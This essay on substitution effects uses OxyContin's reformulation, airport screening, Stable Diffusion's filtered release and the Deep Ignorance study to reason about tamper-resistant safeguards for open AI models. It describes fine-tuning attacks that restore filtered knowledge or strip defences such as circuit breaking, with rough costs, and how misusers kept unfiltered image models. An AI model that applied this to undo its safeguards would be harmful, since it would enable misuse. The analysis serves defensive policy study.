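The term *δ*ₜ measures how much higher the heroin death rate was in year *t* for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009. It stayed close to zero in every year before the redesign, so heroin deaths had followed about the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. It rose from 2011 until the data ended in 2013. The method assumes that the states would have stayed on the same path without the new pill.

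By 2013, a state with one percentage point more misuse before the redesign had seen misuse fall by 0.8 points more and had 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill removed. Alpert and colleagues also estimated that, with no OxyContin misuse to displace, the heroin death rate would have risen by only 21 per cent between 2010 and 2013. The actual rate roughly doubled, so they attribute up to 80 per cent of the increase to the redesign. That figure is less secure than the comparison between states, because no state had zero misuse.

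They then looked for other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Leaving out Florida, where authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely, made little difference. Heroin prices did not fall faster in states with more OxyContin misuse.

To find when the trends changed, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) fitted one curve to the monthly figures before a possible turning point and another to the figures after it. They tried every month from 2009 to 2011 and kept the one at which the two curves differed most clearly. The best fit was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracks showed a significant downward turn in the third quarter of 2010, though one would expect such turns if doctors had simply become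 more cautious about opioids.

Neither group found that the redesign saved lives overall in the first years. Evans et al. write in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death. Their test supports the slightly weaker claim that one-for-one replacement can't be ruled out, because they found only weak evidence of a turning point in heroin and opioid deaths combined. Alpert et al. found no significant change in total overdose deaths, but their estimates are imprecise.

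### How many people switched

In a 2015 survey that both groups of economists cite, Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis asked people in drug treatment how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin. Only 3 per cent had stopped using drugs. If the third and the 3 per cent are both shares of everyone asked, then about 92 per cent of those who left OxyContin (33 out of 36) switched to other drugs, and nearly two-thirds went to heroin. Both figures are probably too high, because the survey excluded people who had quit without treatment.

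The death figures give a rough check on the survey. A percentage point of misuse is about 1,000 people in 100,000, so the estimate by Alpert and colleagues means about three extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 5 in 1,000 heroin users die of an overdose each year. At that rate, three deaths would mean roughly 600 heroin users. This is close to the survey's figure, but both calculations are crude and could agree by luck.

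Under the choice model's net-harm condition, displacement on that scale could cancel the benefit. Evans and his co-authors put the yearly death rate among people who take painkillers recreationally at 1.5 in 1,000. Since heroin is a little over three times as deadly, the redesign would increase deaths if more than 30 per cent of the people who left OxyContin took up heroin. The threshold is probably higher, because 1.5 in 1,000 is an average that includes people who take an occasional pill, and those who crushed OxyContin ran greater risks. If their death rate was 3 in 1,000, total deaths would stay the same if 60 per cent switched to heroin.

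### Heroin or other pills

Zhang and Guth (2021) argue in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* that most of these users did not go straight to heroin. Purdue had lost its patent in 2004, and other companies were selling large amounts of oxycodone that people could still crush. Earlier researchers had relied on a figure from 2002, when OxyContin made up 68 per cent of oxycodone sold by weight. Zhang and Guth used newly released records of every pill shipment and found that the share was 18 per cent by 2006 and never rose above 35 per cent before 2015.

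Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas, estimating exposure to OxyContin and to generic oxycodone separately. In areas where OxyContin misuse had been high, generic oxycodone replaced about 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales. Of the two, only generic exposure predicted later heroin deaths. When they left generic oxycodone out of the calculation, they got the earlier result, in which OxyContin appeared responsible. They conclude that the redesign had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths.

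Zhang and Guth's method also has a weak point. The national survey asked about OxyContin by name but not about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, arguing that people call generic pills "percs". They then multiplied each state's misuse rate by local sales, which include pills taken as prescribed. Exposure to OxyContin and exposure to generic oxycodone also tend to be high in the same places, which makes their effects hard to separate. However, a general spread of generic pills would not explain why heroin deaths turned upwards in the month after the redesign.

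The studies disagree mainly about which opioids people switched to. Both sides find that OxyContin misuse fell, many users turned to other opioids and total deaths did not fall. If the earlier studies are right, the redesign pushed people towards more dangerous drugs. If Zhang and Guth are right, the closest parallel in AI is a developer that hardens its own model while its competitors' similar models stay easy to alter.

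### A milder route made costlier

According to the earlier studies, the redesign was a failure of marginal deterrence, the principle that worse acts should be deterred more strongly than milder ones. Crushed OxyContin was dangerous, but its users knew the dose and the ingredient. Heroin varied in strength and could contain anything. The redesign made the pills harder to crush, while heroin remained as cheap and as easy to find as before. Heroin therefore became the better option for people who had only slightly preferred the pill.

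If this explanation is correct, the redesign should have worked better where heroin was hard to get. Evans, Lieber and Power tested this by sorting states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths in 2008 and 2009 were above or below the median. They used heroin deaths as a sign of how easily people could buy the drug. After the redesign, heroin and opioid deaths combined grew more slowly than before in the three groups where oxycodone, heroin or both had been scarce, but not in states with plenty of both. Among states with high oxycodone shipments, the difference between those with much heroin and those with little was statistically significant, though the slowdown looks smaller when the data run past 2012.

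Whether the redesign saved lives seems to have depended less on the pill than on the local heroin trade. Purdue had no control over that trade, just as an AI developer has no control over the models that others release. An older model is usually a less dangerous substitute, so the nearest equivalent of heroin would be another company's model that is more capable and easier to alter.

### Existing users and people who never started

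People who already depended on OxyContin had strong reasons to look for a replacement, unlike people who had never tried it. Many expected the redesign to reduce deaths gradually, because fewer people would start using the drug and the number of dependent users would shrink. Evans and his co-authors calculated that this might eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year, which is small compared with the more than 10,000 heroin deaths in 2014.

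Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found no sign of that benefit. Overdose deaths kept rising faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. They estimate that, compared with a country with no initial OxyContin misuse, the redesign added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, a 14 per cent increase, and 11.6 in 2017, which more than doubled the rate. Like the 80 per cent figure, these estimates depend on extending the pattern to a state with zero misuse, and the objection about generic oxycodone applies to them too.

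Much of the later increase came from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. Dealers began mixing it into heroin on a large scale around 2013. Deaths from synthetic opioids then rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Cocaine deaths rose in the same states, almost entirely in cases that also involved a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula argue that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, suppliers met the demand with a cheaper and deadlier product, and this product then reached people who had never used OxyContin. The choice model treats the next-best alternative as fixed, but here displacement seems to have made it worse. Something similar could happen in AI if attackers who can no longer tamper with models themselves become steady customers of people who sell altered ones.

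Powell and Pacula checked whether the number of new users fell by counting people who entered drug treatment for the first time. These admissions rose faster in the more exposed states, both for heroin and for opioids as a whole. The measure is imperfect, since someone who had crushed pills for years and sought help only after moving to heroin would count as new. The result is reasonable evidence against a large drop in new users, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

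A study of 12- to 21-year-olds, summarised in the review *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, found that new cases of OxyContin misuse halved between 2010 and 2012. New misuse of other prescription opioids did not fall in the same way, so some of the young people who never tried OxyContin may have started on something else.

Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, cite a study that found the reformulation had no significant effect on how many people began using heroin or misused painkillers. Using the same kind of state comparison with data up to 2019, they found that drug arrests and car theft rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been high. They suggest that some people stole cars to pay for heroin.

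### Which group AI attackers resemble

Criminals who already use AI for fraud, and state programmes with a weapon to build, are more like existing OxyContin users, because they wanted the result before they met the safeguard and will still want it afterwards. But a dependent person who stops taking opioids suffers withdrawal, while a fraudster who loses a useful model loses only money and can take up other work if the returns fall far enough. The switching rates among OxyContin users therefore probably overestimate switching by attackers with only a modest stake in AI help. They may be about right for people set on a particular act of violence, whose determination does not depend on profit.

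Casual users look more like the young people who never started. Many would misuse a model only because it was easy, and some wouldn't otherwise think of it. But newcomers aren't attached to one product. Someone who first tries to misuse AI a year from now can choose any open model released by then, including the uncensored variants. Hardening one developer's newest model may halve the number of people who start with that model, as the new pill did among the young, but it may reduce the total number who start by much less.

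For drugs, the benefit of fewer new users should grow as existing users recover or die. Open models have no similar turnover unless older models become too weak to be worth misusing, and that would help only if the newer models were also hard to alter.

The OxyContin figures also show that counting people can be misleading. Between 2010 and 2014, fewer than 1 per cent of Americans who had taken painkillers recreationally in the past year had ever used heroin. Evans and colleagues think that the total number of people misusing opioids, including heroin, probably fell after the redesign. Deaths did not fall, because the few who switched to heroin faced a much higher risk of dying. Similarly, a safeguard that stopped nine in ten people from tampering with an AI model might not reduce serious harm if the remaining tenth were the people planning it.

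## Airport metal detectors and the choices of terrorist groups

Most people who crushed OxyContin and then gave it up looked for another opioid, because they wanted an opioid's effect. A political group that hijacks an aircraft usually wants publicity, money or the release of prisoners, which it can also seek in other ways. After American airports began screening every passenger in 1973, hijackings of American airliners fell from about 25 a year to about three. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later found that terrorists had turned to kidnappings and assassinations, though the evidence for that switch is weaker than the evidence for the fall in hijackings.

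### The end of the hijacking wave

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted eight hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, including failed attempts, then 124 in the next five years and only 11 from 1973 to the autumn of 1976. Most of the early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. In 1969, 96 per cent of hijackers tried to go there, but by 1972 only a quarter did, as word got back about how Cuba treated them. Others wanted money. In November 1971 a man calling himself D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and vanished. All seventeen people who tried to copy him failed.

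According to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), airlines in 1969 had enough political influence to block any security measure that inconvenienced their customers. The US government overruled them only after several more years of hijackings. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to screen all passengers and hand luggage electronically for weapons. A month later, the United States and Cuba each agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and the US aviation regulator required police at every checkpoint.

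Landes used data up to the end of 1972 to estimate how hijackings responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of sentences. To separate the effect of screening from other causes, he then forecast hijackings for 1973 to 1976, assuming no screening and a chance of capture fixed at its 1972 level of 81 per cent. He predicted 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred (his summary says 41 to 67). About 55 per cent of the reduction came from screening, which stopped or discouraged people before they boarded. The rest came from the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun.

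Landes tested some observers' view that hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, using hijackings outside the United States to measure the fad's strength. By his estimates, a fad half as strong in 1968–72 would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19 per cent, whereas raising the chance of capture from 45 to 80 per cent would have cut them by 55 to 63 per cent. But hijackings elsewhere also fell, from about 35 a year to about 15, and his rough measure may not capture all of the fad's effect.

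Screening added about $194 million to security costs over the period, or $3.2 million to $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, without counting passengers' time. Landes counted only hijackings, so if some would-be hijackers attacked in other ways, each attack prevented cost more than he calculated.

### A model in which attacks affect one another

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for those other attacks. They used quarterly counts of each kind of transnational terrorist attack (one that involves more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each kind in a quarter from recent attacks of every kind, so it can pick up a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings. For each policy, they added a term that switches on when the policy begins, a method called intervention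 analysis.

With only two kinds of attack and one policy, a model of this type looks like this:

*H*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *H*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *K*ₜ₋₁ + *d* × *S*ₜ + error

*K*ₜ = *a′* + *b′* × *H*ₜ₋₁ + *c′* × *K*ₜ₋₁ + *d′* × *S*ₜ + error

*H*ₜ and *K*ₜ are the numbers of hijackings and kidnappings in quarter *t*, and *S*ₜ is 0 before screening and 1 afterwards. If *d* is negative and *d′* is positive, then when screening began, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose by more than would be expected from the recent pattern of attacks.

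The terms for past attacks also let the effect build up over time. Suppose that screening directly prevents three hijackings a quarter (*d* = −3) and that each hijacking normally leads to half a hijacking in the next quarter (*b* = 0.5). Leaving kidnappings aside, there are 3 fewer hijackings in the first quarter and 4.5 fewer in the second, and the reduction approaches 6 a quarter. These numbers are invented, but Holden estimated in 1986 that each successful American hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days (cited in Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*).

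Two kinds of attack are substitutes if making one harder leads terrorists to use the other more, and complements if it leads them to use both less. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of both relationships.

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, diplomatic incidents | Kidnappings, assassinations, barricade missions (seizing a building and holding hostages) |
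| Stronger embassies, in the long run | Barricade missions | Assassinations |
| The Reagan government's "get tough" laws of 1984 and 1986 raid on Libya | No noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests | None noted |

Bocchino explains the embassy result in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article on Enders's research. As embassies became harder to attack, terrorists attacked embassy staff outside the grounds.

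### How much of the fall moved elsewhere

According to Bocchino, Enders found that airport screening led terrorists to replace hijackings one for one with other complex attacks, such as kidnappings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, reports a similar result from a later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), which pooled five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.25 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no significant change in the two combined.

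At face value, the displaced share is slightly above 100 per cent, so harm would have fallen only if the average replacement attack did less than about 92 per cent of the harm of a hijacking (6.25 ÷ 6.8). That seems unlikely if assassinations replaced hijackings in which the passengers were unhurt. Sandler concluded that the move from attacking buildings to attacking people had led to more deaths. The US National Science Foundation reports his view that there may have been fewer incidents as a result, but with greater harm to people.

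The five studies behind the pooled figures are less independent than they look. Four used data from the same two decades, and Enders and Sandler co-wrote three. None could compare terrorists who faced screening with similar terrorists who did not, so any other lasting change in early 1973, including the agreement with Cuba, could look like an effect of screening. Dugan and colleagues count six major anti-hijacking policies between October 1970 and February 1973, so it is hard to separate the effect of any one of them.

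Dugan and colleagues' findings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other attacks. They analysed 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985, estimating how each policy affected the time until the next attempt. The measures of early 1973 made new attempts less likely overall. But when they separated terrorists from people who wanted money or transport, the policies significantly reduced only the non-terrorist hijackings. If terrorists kept hijacking as often as before, they had not switched to other attacks, and the rise in kidnappings and assassinations must have had another cause.

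This is not necessarily a refutation, for two reasons. Terrorists carried out a minority of hijackings, so a real fall among them could be too small to detect. The study also dates the metal detectors from February 1973, although many foreign airports installed them later, which would make any effect on terrorists who boarded abroad harder to detect. START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, a summary from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, takes a middle position, reporting that metal detectors reduced hijackings but were not effective against other kinds of attack. This evidence makes some switching by terrorist groups plausible, but the one-for-one figure is too uncertain to apply to other cases.

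Screening clearly discouraged people with no larger campaign. Once they could no longer expect to reach Cuba or keep a ransom, few had any reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. Screening may even have discouraged people whom courts judged mentally ill, who made up 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 and 2 of the 12 caught afterwards. Landes reasons that if such people had ignored the risk, their share would have risen when the others stopped. Twelve cases are too few to establish that screening deterred them, but nothing in these figures suggests that they were impossible to deter.

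### Raising one price or cutting the whole budget

A terrorist group can change its methods more easily than the Mexican car thieves, who needed one particular model, because several kinds of attack can serve the same political aim. It has limited money, weapons and trained members, but it can usually move them from one method to another.

Suppose a group has $100,000 a year, a hijacking costs $20,000 and a kidnapping $25,000, and both bring the same publicity. The group carries out five hijackings a year. If screening raises the cost of a hijacking to $50,000, the group switches to four kidnappings. Its attacks fall by a fifth, and raising the cost of a hijacking to $1 million would not reduce them further. If the authorities instead seize half of the group's money, it can afford only two attacks of either kind, or two kidnappings if screening has also raised the cost of hijacking.

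*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) makes the same distinction between defensive measures, which make attacks harder or less likely to succeed, and offensive ones, which strike at the group itself. It also lists policies that make peaceful action easier, which would draw members away from every kind of attack. In Bocchino's article, Enders favours cutting terrorists' resources by freezing assets and reducing recruits, because this hinders all attacks, while guarding one kind of target encourages terrorists to switch to others.

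His data offer some support. Terrorist incidents against the United States began to decline shortly after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Enders and Sandler attribute partly to fewer states sponsoring terrorism. But Marxist ideology lost its appeal at the same time, so the loss of money may not explain the whole decline. The typical attack also became far deadlier as religious groups became dominant, so a cut in resources can reduce the number of attacks without reducing the number of deaths.

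Poorer groups may also change their methods. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), Enders, Sandler and Jon Cauley found that terrorism surged after the United States bombed Libya in 1986. Attacks that needed many resources then fell for a sustained period, while threats and hoaxes became more common. The raid may not have caused that fall, since Enders and Sandler also argue that groups use up weapons and money in busy periods and need quiet ones to rebuild. Either way, the groups seem to have switched to cheaper and mostly less harmful acts. Screening, by contrast, made hijacking harder but left groups with the money for an assassination.

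### What a committed small group could do instead

Of the four attacker tiers, committed individuals and small groups are the most like the terrorists in these studies. They have little money and a fixed aim, which doesn't change when one AI model becomes harder to tamper with. Airport screening was a barrier to an attack itself, whereas tamper resistance is a barrier to one source of help, so the group may not even have to change its plan if an older model is good enough.

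The barrier matters more if a group's other sources of help are too weak for the task. A group that needs expert guidance may then have to find a willing expert or drop the plan, and for a biological attack it would still have to pay for the laboratory work. If the group has no substitute and pays for tampering, it also has less money for everything else. Spending $5,000 of a $10,000 budget on tampering, for example, would leave it with half.

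Pushing a group towards a different attack can still be worthwhile if the new attack does less harm. For example, if a planned pathogen release would kill 10,000 people but has a one per cent chance of success, its expected toll is 100 deaths. If the group switches to a bombing that would kill ten people and has a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected toll falls to five. After 1973, terrorists who switched from hijacking to assassination moved to a more harmful kind of attack. A barrier to the most destructive kind of AI help is therefore more likely to reduce harm than a barrier to help with attacks that have equally deadly substitutes.

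Displacement can also help defenders when attackers switch to a route where they are detected. A group might ask a hosted model or a human expert for help because that looks easier than tampering. If the request leads to an arrest or the loss of equipment, the group has fewer resources for every kind of attack. A group that can use an older model offline has little reason to take that risk.

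## Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the users who kept the older model

When the start-up Stability AI released a safer version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in late 2022, many users stayed with the old one. Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions, and anyone can download it and run it on a good home computer. For version 2.0, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data, mainly to stop people from making child abuse imagery. But version 1.5 was already public, and two years later offenders were still using models built on it.

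### From version 1.5 to version 2.1

Runway, not Stability AI, released version 1.5 in October 2022, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-protection charity Thorn. Runway built on work by a research group in Munich and used computing power from Stability AI. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned images on the web. They included sexual images of adults. A year after the release, Thiel (2023) found that they also included many hundreds of known images of child abuse, as reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

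Stability AI released version 2.0 in late November and announced in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* that an automatic filter had removed adult content from the training data. On 30 November, in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) called the new pictures noticeably better and the company's choices controversial. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, argued that an open model should not learn from both sexual images and images of children, and chose to drop the sexual ones.

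The filter therefore worked as a safeguard by keeping knowledge out of the model, but nobody designed it to resist tampering. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque tells his critics that they can fine-tune sexual content back in, and that adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it.

Artnet News reported that users complained on Reddit and Discord that the company was censoring them. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. However, the filter was only one of several changes. Version 2.0 also used a different component to interpret prompts, and it knew fewer artists and celebrities, so prompts that had worked well in version 1 stopped working. Someone who went back to 1.5 may have wanted sexual images, a favourite painter's style or the old results.

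The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. A model card hosted by Microsoft lists its threshold as 0.1 and describes that as conservative. If this was the original setting, Stability AI dropped every picture that the filter gave more than a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe, and most pictures near that line would have been harmless. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that users had to work harder to get good images of people. The company loosened the filter so that it still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. It then trained 2.0 further on the larger set of pictures and released the result as version 2.1 on 7 December, within weeks of releasing 2.0.

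Stability AI said it had listened to its users, who had leverage because they could go back to Stable Diffusion 1.5 for free. Stability AI had a stronger reason to back down than Ford had in Mexico, since its safeguard was driving some users away.

### Which models people used for abusive images

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, described how hobbyists had made open models steadily better at realistic adult content, and how offenders were using the same models to make images of child abuse. According to Thorn's later summary, fewer than one per cent of the abuse files shared in a sample of online child abuse communities in mid-2023 were photorealistic AI images. A later check found that the share was still about one per cent, but the proportion of AI images that looked photographic had risen from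 66 to 82.8 per cent.

The number can rise while the share stays steady, and even one per cent of this material is a lot. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, identified more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated ones in 2023, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Casper and colleagues, citing the foundation's 2024 report among others, describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making such images. Thorn reports that in late 2024 the most popular models in these communities were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual images.

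Sexual deepfakes of adults have left a clearer record because people openly share the models used to make them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 model variants on the sharing site Civitai that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity. Users downloaded these variants almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a closer check of about 2,000 deepfake variants, 96 per cent depicted women.

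Most of these variants were small add-ons that let an existing model depict a particular person. Someone with a powerful home computer could make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. The site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to hide a variant's purpose. The 14.5 per cent tagged "sexy" may therefore not accurately reflect how many people used them for sexual images.

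According to the same study, in about January 2025 people were still downloading 1.5 more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion there were 1.5 and a later model called XL, ahead of both 2.0 and 2.1.

Download counts are poor evidence of misuse. Artists and researchers also download 1.5, one person may download it many times, and some programs fetch a fresh copy automatically. The counts can also understate misuse, because a single downloaded copy can produce any number of images on a private computer, and people pass models around in closed groups. There is also no count from the winter of 2022–23 of users who tried 2.0 and went back. The case that many stayed with 1.5 for sexual images rests on the complaints, its later popularity and the investigators' findings. By December 2023, Stanford's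 researchers were calling 1.5 the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### What the filter achieved

Someone who first tried Stable Diffusion in 2023 could get version 1.5 as easily as 2.1, so the filter could stop only people who didn't know this or didn't care enough to look. It may have done more for people with no bad intentions. Earlier research cited by Hawkins and colleagues found that image models sexualise women more often than men, and a model trained on few sexual images should do this less.

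Many of the least skilled people who misuse image models never choose the model themselves. Thorn reports that children who make fake nudes of classmates use ready-made apps and websites. The operators of those services decide which model to run, and nothing required them to use the filtered version.

People who could fine-tune a model could have tampered with 2.0 but had little reason to. Version 2.0 was better than 1.5 at buildings, interiors and landscapes but worse at people. For anyone who wanted sexual images, its advantage over 1.5 was about zero or negative, so under the choice model they would have lost almost nothing even if nobody could undo the filter.

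Thousands of hobbyists kept training Stable Diffusion 1.5 further and sharing the results, so less skilled users could download improved versions. The model therefore became more useful with age, whereas an old car without an immobiliser wears out. Some of this work probably contributed to the rise in photorealistic abuse images between Thorn's two checks, when 1.5 was still the offenders' usual starting point. A newer model with a safeguard had to compete with 1.5 and everything that people had built on it.

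This supply depended on few people. Only 2,804 Civitai users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity variants, and one of them had uploaded 975. On average, people downloaded each variant about 430 times, so if making one had cost $10,000, its maker could in principle have recovered the money by charging about $23 a download. But tips for all the celebrity variants together came to only about $1,500, or roughly four cents per variant. Most makers would presumably have stopped well before the cost reached $10,000, and the people who relied on them would have lost their supply unless someone started selling. Adding a person's likeness is a different task from restoring what a filter removed, but the same kind of hobbyist did both.

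Thorn thinks better data cleaning by the original developers would probably have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had also followed good practice, since offenders prefer the hobbyists' models. This is a reasonable guess, given how much training the hobbyists were willing to do for free. But nobody has observed what they would have done without an unfiltered model to start from. Adding the missing knowledge to a filtered model would have taken more images and computing than improving a model that already had it, and some hobbyists might not have bothered.

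### Taking version 1.5 down

In December 2023 Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models trained on the tainted data where feasible. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making the older Stable Diffusion disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet. On 29 August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked the company why it was still public. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

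Copies remained easy to find. Thorn noted that other platforms did not appear to have removed the model too, and a user on Hugging Face advised people to switch to another copy. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, labelled as a mirror of Runway's deleted page, was still online in August 2026. The three million monthly downloads in the study by Hawkins and colleagues came about four months after Runway deleted its page. Downloads may have been higher before, but demand had clearly moved to other copies.

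Runway could delete only its own page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Stability AI, which had built the filtered successor, did not control that page. Most people who download 1.5 want it for ordinary purposes, such as running old software or repeating earlier research, so reputable sites have a reason to keep hosting it.

Variants that depict real people have fewer defenders. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban them, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them in an organised effort to preserve them. That is about 15 per cent of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months before the ban. The share that was saved could be lower, because Civitai had probably gained more models before the ban, or higher, because others may have reappeared elsewhere. People probably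 also saved the popular ones first. Even so, the ban seems to have made many variants harder to find, which matters to someone who wants a picture of a particular person and does not know how to make a variant.

Proactive moderation also had some effect before the ban. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no model there designed to produce photorealistic images of children. Such rules keep casual visitors from coming across these models, but do not affect offenders who trade them privately.

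### When a better model arrived

For deepfakes, Flux was the first model for which the study found clear signs of a move away from Stable Diffusion. The company Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024, with better images than earlier open models and cheap customisation. The number of new celebrity variants on Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues examined the more popular variants of both model families:

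| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Time available by the end of 2024 | More than two years | Under five months |
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Share designed to depict a real person | 7.3% | 29% |
| Downloads of those variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Deepfake variants of Flux gathered almost as many downloads in less than five months as those of Stable Diffusion had in more than two years. The data do not track individuals, so the Flux downloads may come from new users as well as people who switched. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had nearly three times as many monthly downloads as the main version of Flux.

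A safeguard in Flux that made it hard to add a person's likeness would have had more effect than Stability AI's filter did in 2022. Deepfake makers wanted Flux for its quality, so they would have had to work around the safeguard or settle for worse pictures. They gave up nothing by staying on 1.5 when 2.0 came out. Once a good enough model has been released without a safeguard, misusers can keep using it, and they lose little by doing so until newer models are clearly better at what they want. Version 2.0 made better landscapes, but that gave deepfake makers no reason to switch. A clearly better model for deepfakes came almost two years after the release of 1.5.

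Developers of video models had another chance to add safeguards before capable models were released. Image generators do not make video, so before 2025 abusers' main alternatives were face-swapping tools, which need an existing video. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a small number of open-weight video models have already become the dominant tools for making photorealistic, non-consensual sexual videos. The paper argues that data filtering and other safeguards will still substantially affect how easy such videos are to make. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a guide, that effect will depend on how much better the next video models are than the ones people have already downloaded.

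## Filtering biological knowledge out of language models

When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of its training data, its founder told unhappy users that they could put the material back by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore dangerous biological knowledge filtered out of a language model's training data. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with earlier defences. Even so, the longest fine-tuning attack tested would cost only about $100 to $200 in rented computing. Anyone planning a biological attack would also need a laboratory, materials and skill, so it isn't obvious that a higher tampering cost would change their plans.

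### Removing the knowledge before training

The researchers, most of them at the non-profit group EleutherAI or the British government's AI Security Institute, started with about 410 million web documents. They had an AI model list some 6,000 technical terms from papers related to biological weapons, and their filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents. For the last stage of training, which used a smaller set with more scientific text, one version of the filter passed the flagged documents to a second AI model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

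They then trained several models that were identical except for the filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other AI models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

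On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered ones 34 to 35 per cent. On a harder version, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered ones 24 to 27 per cent, about what guessing would give. Filtering hardly changed scores on general knowledge. The gaps in biology look modest partly because the unfiltered model was weak. The researchers had stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the original test, to save money for the filtering experiments.

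### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights slightly after it processes a small batch of text. O'Brien and his co-authors fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers on the topics they had removed. The ten earlier studies they compared with their own used at most 3,000 steps.

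All the models improved on the test, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered one at the end. Circuit breaking, the main alternative defence, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing when a harmful topic comes up. It failed after a small amount of tampering, and even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid it. The filtered models learned no dangerous biology from such articles.

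In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, EleutherAI's researchers say they expect that enough good data would restore the missing knowledge. They hope only that the defence will hold against people who have little data. They tested it with the best attacks they could devise, but someone else might find a better one.

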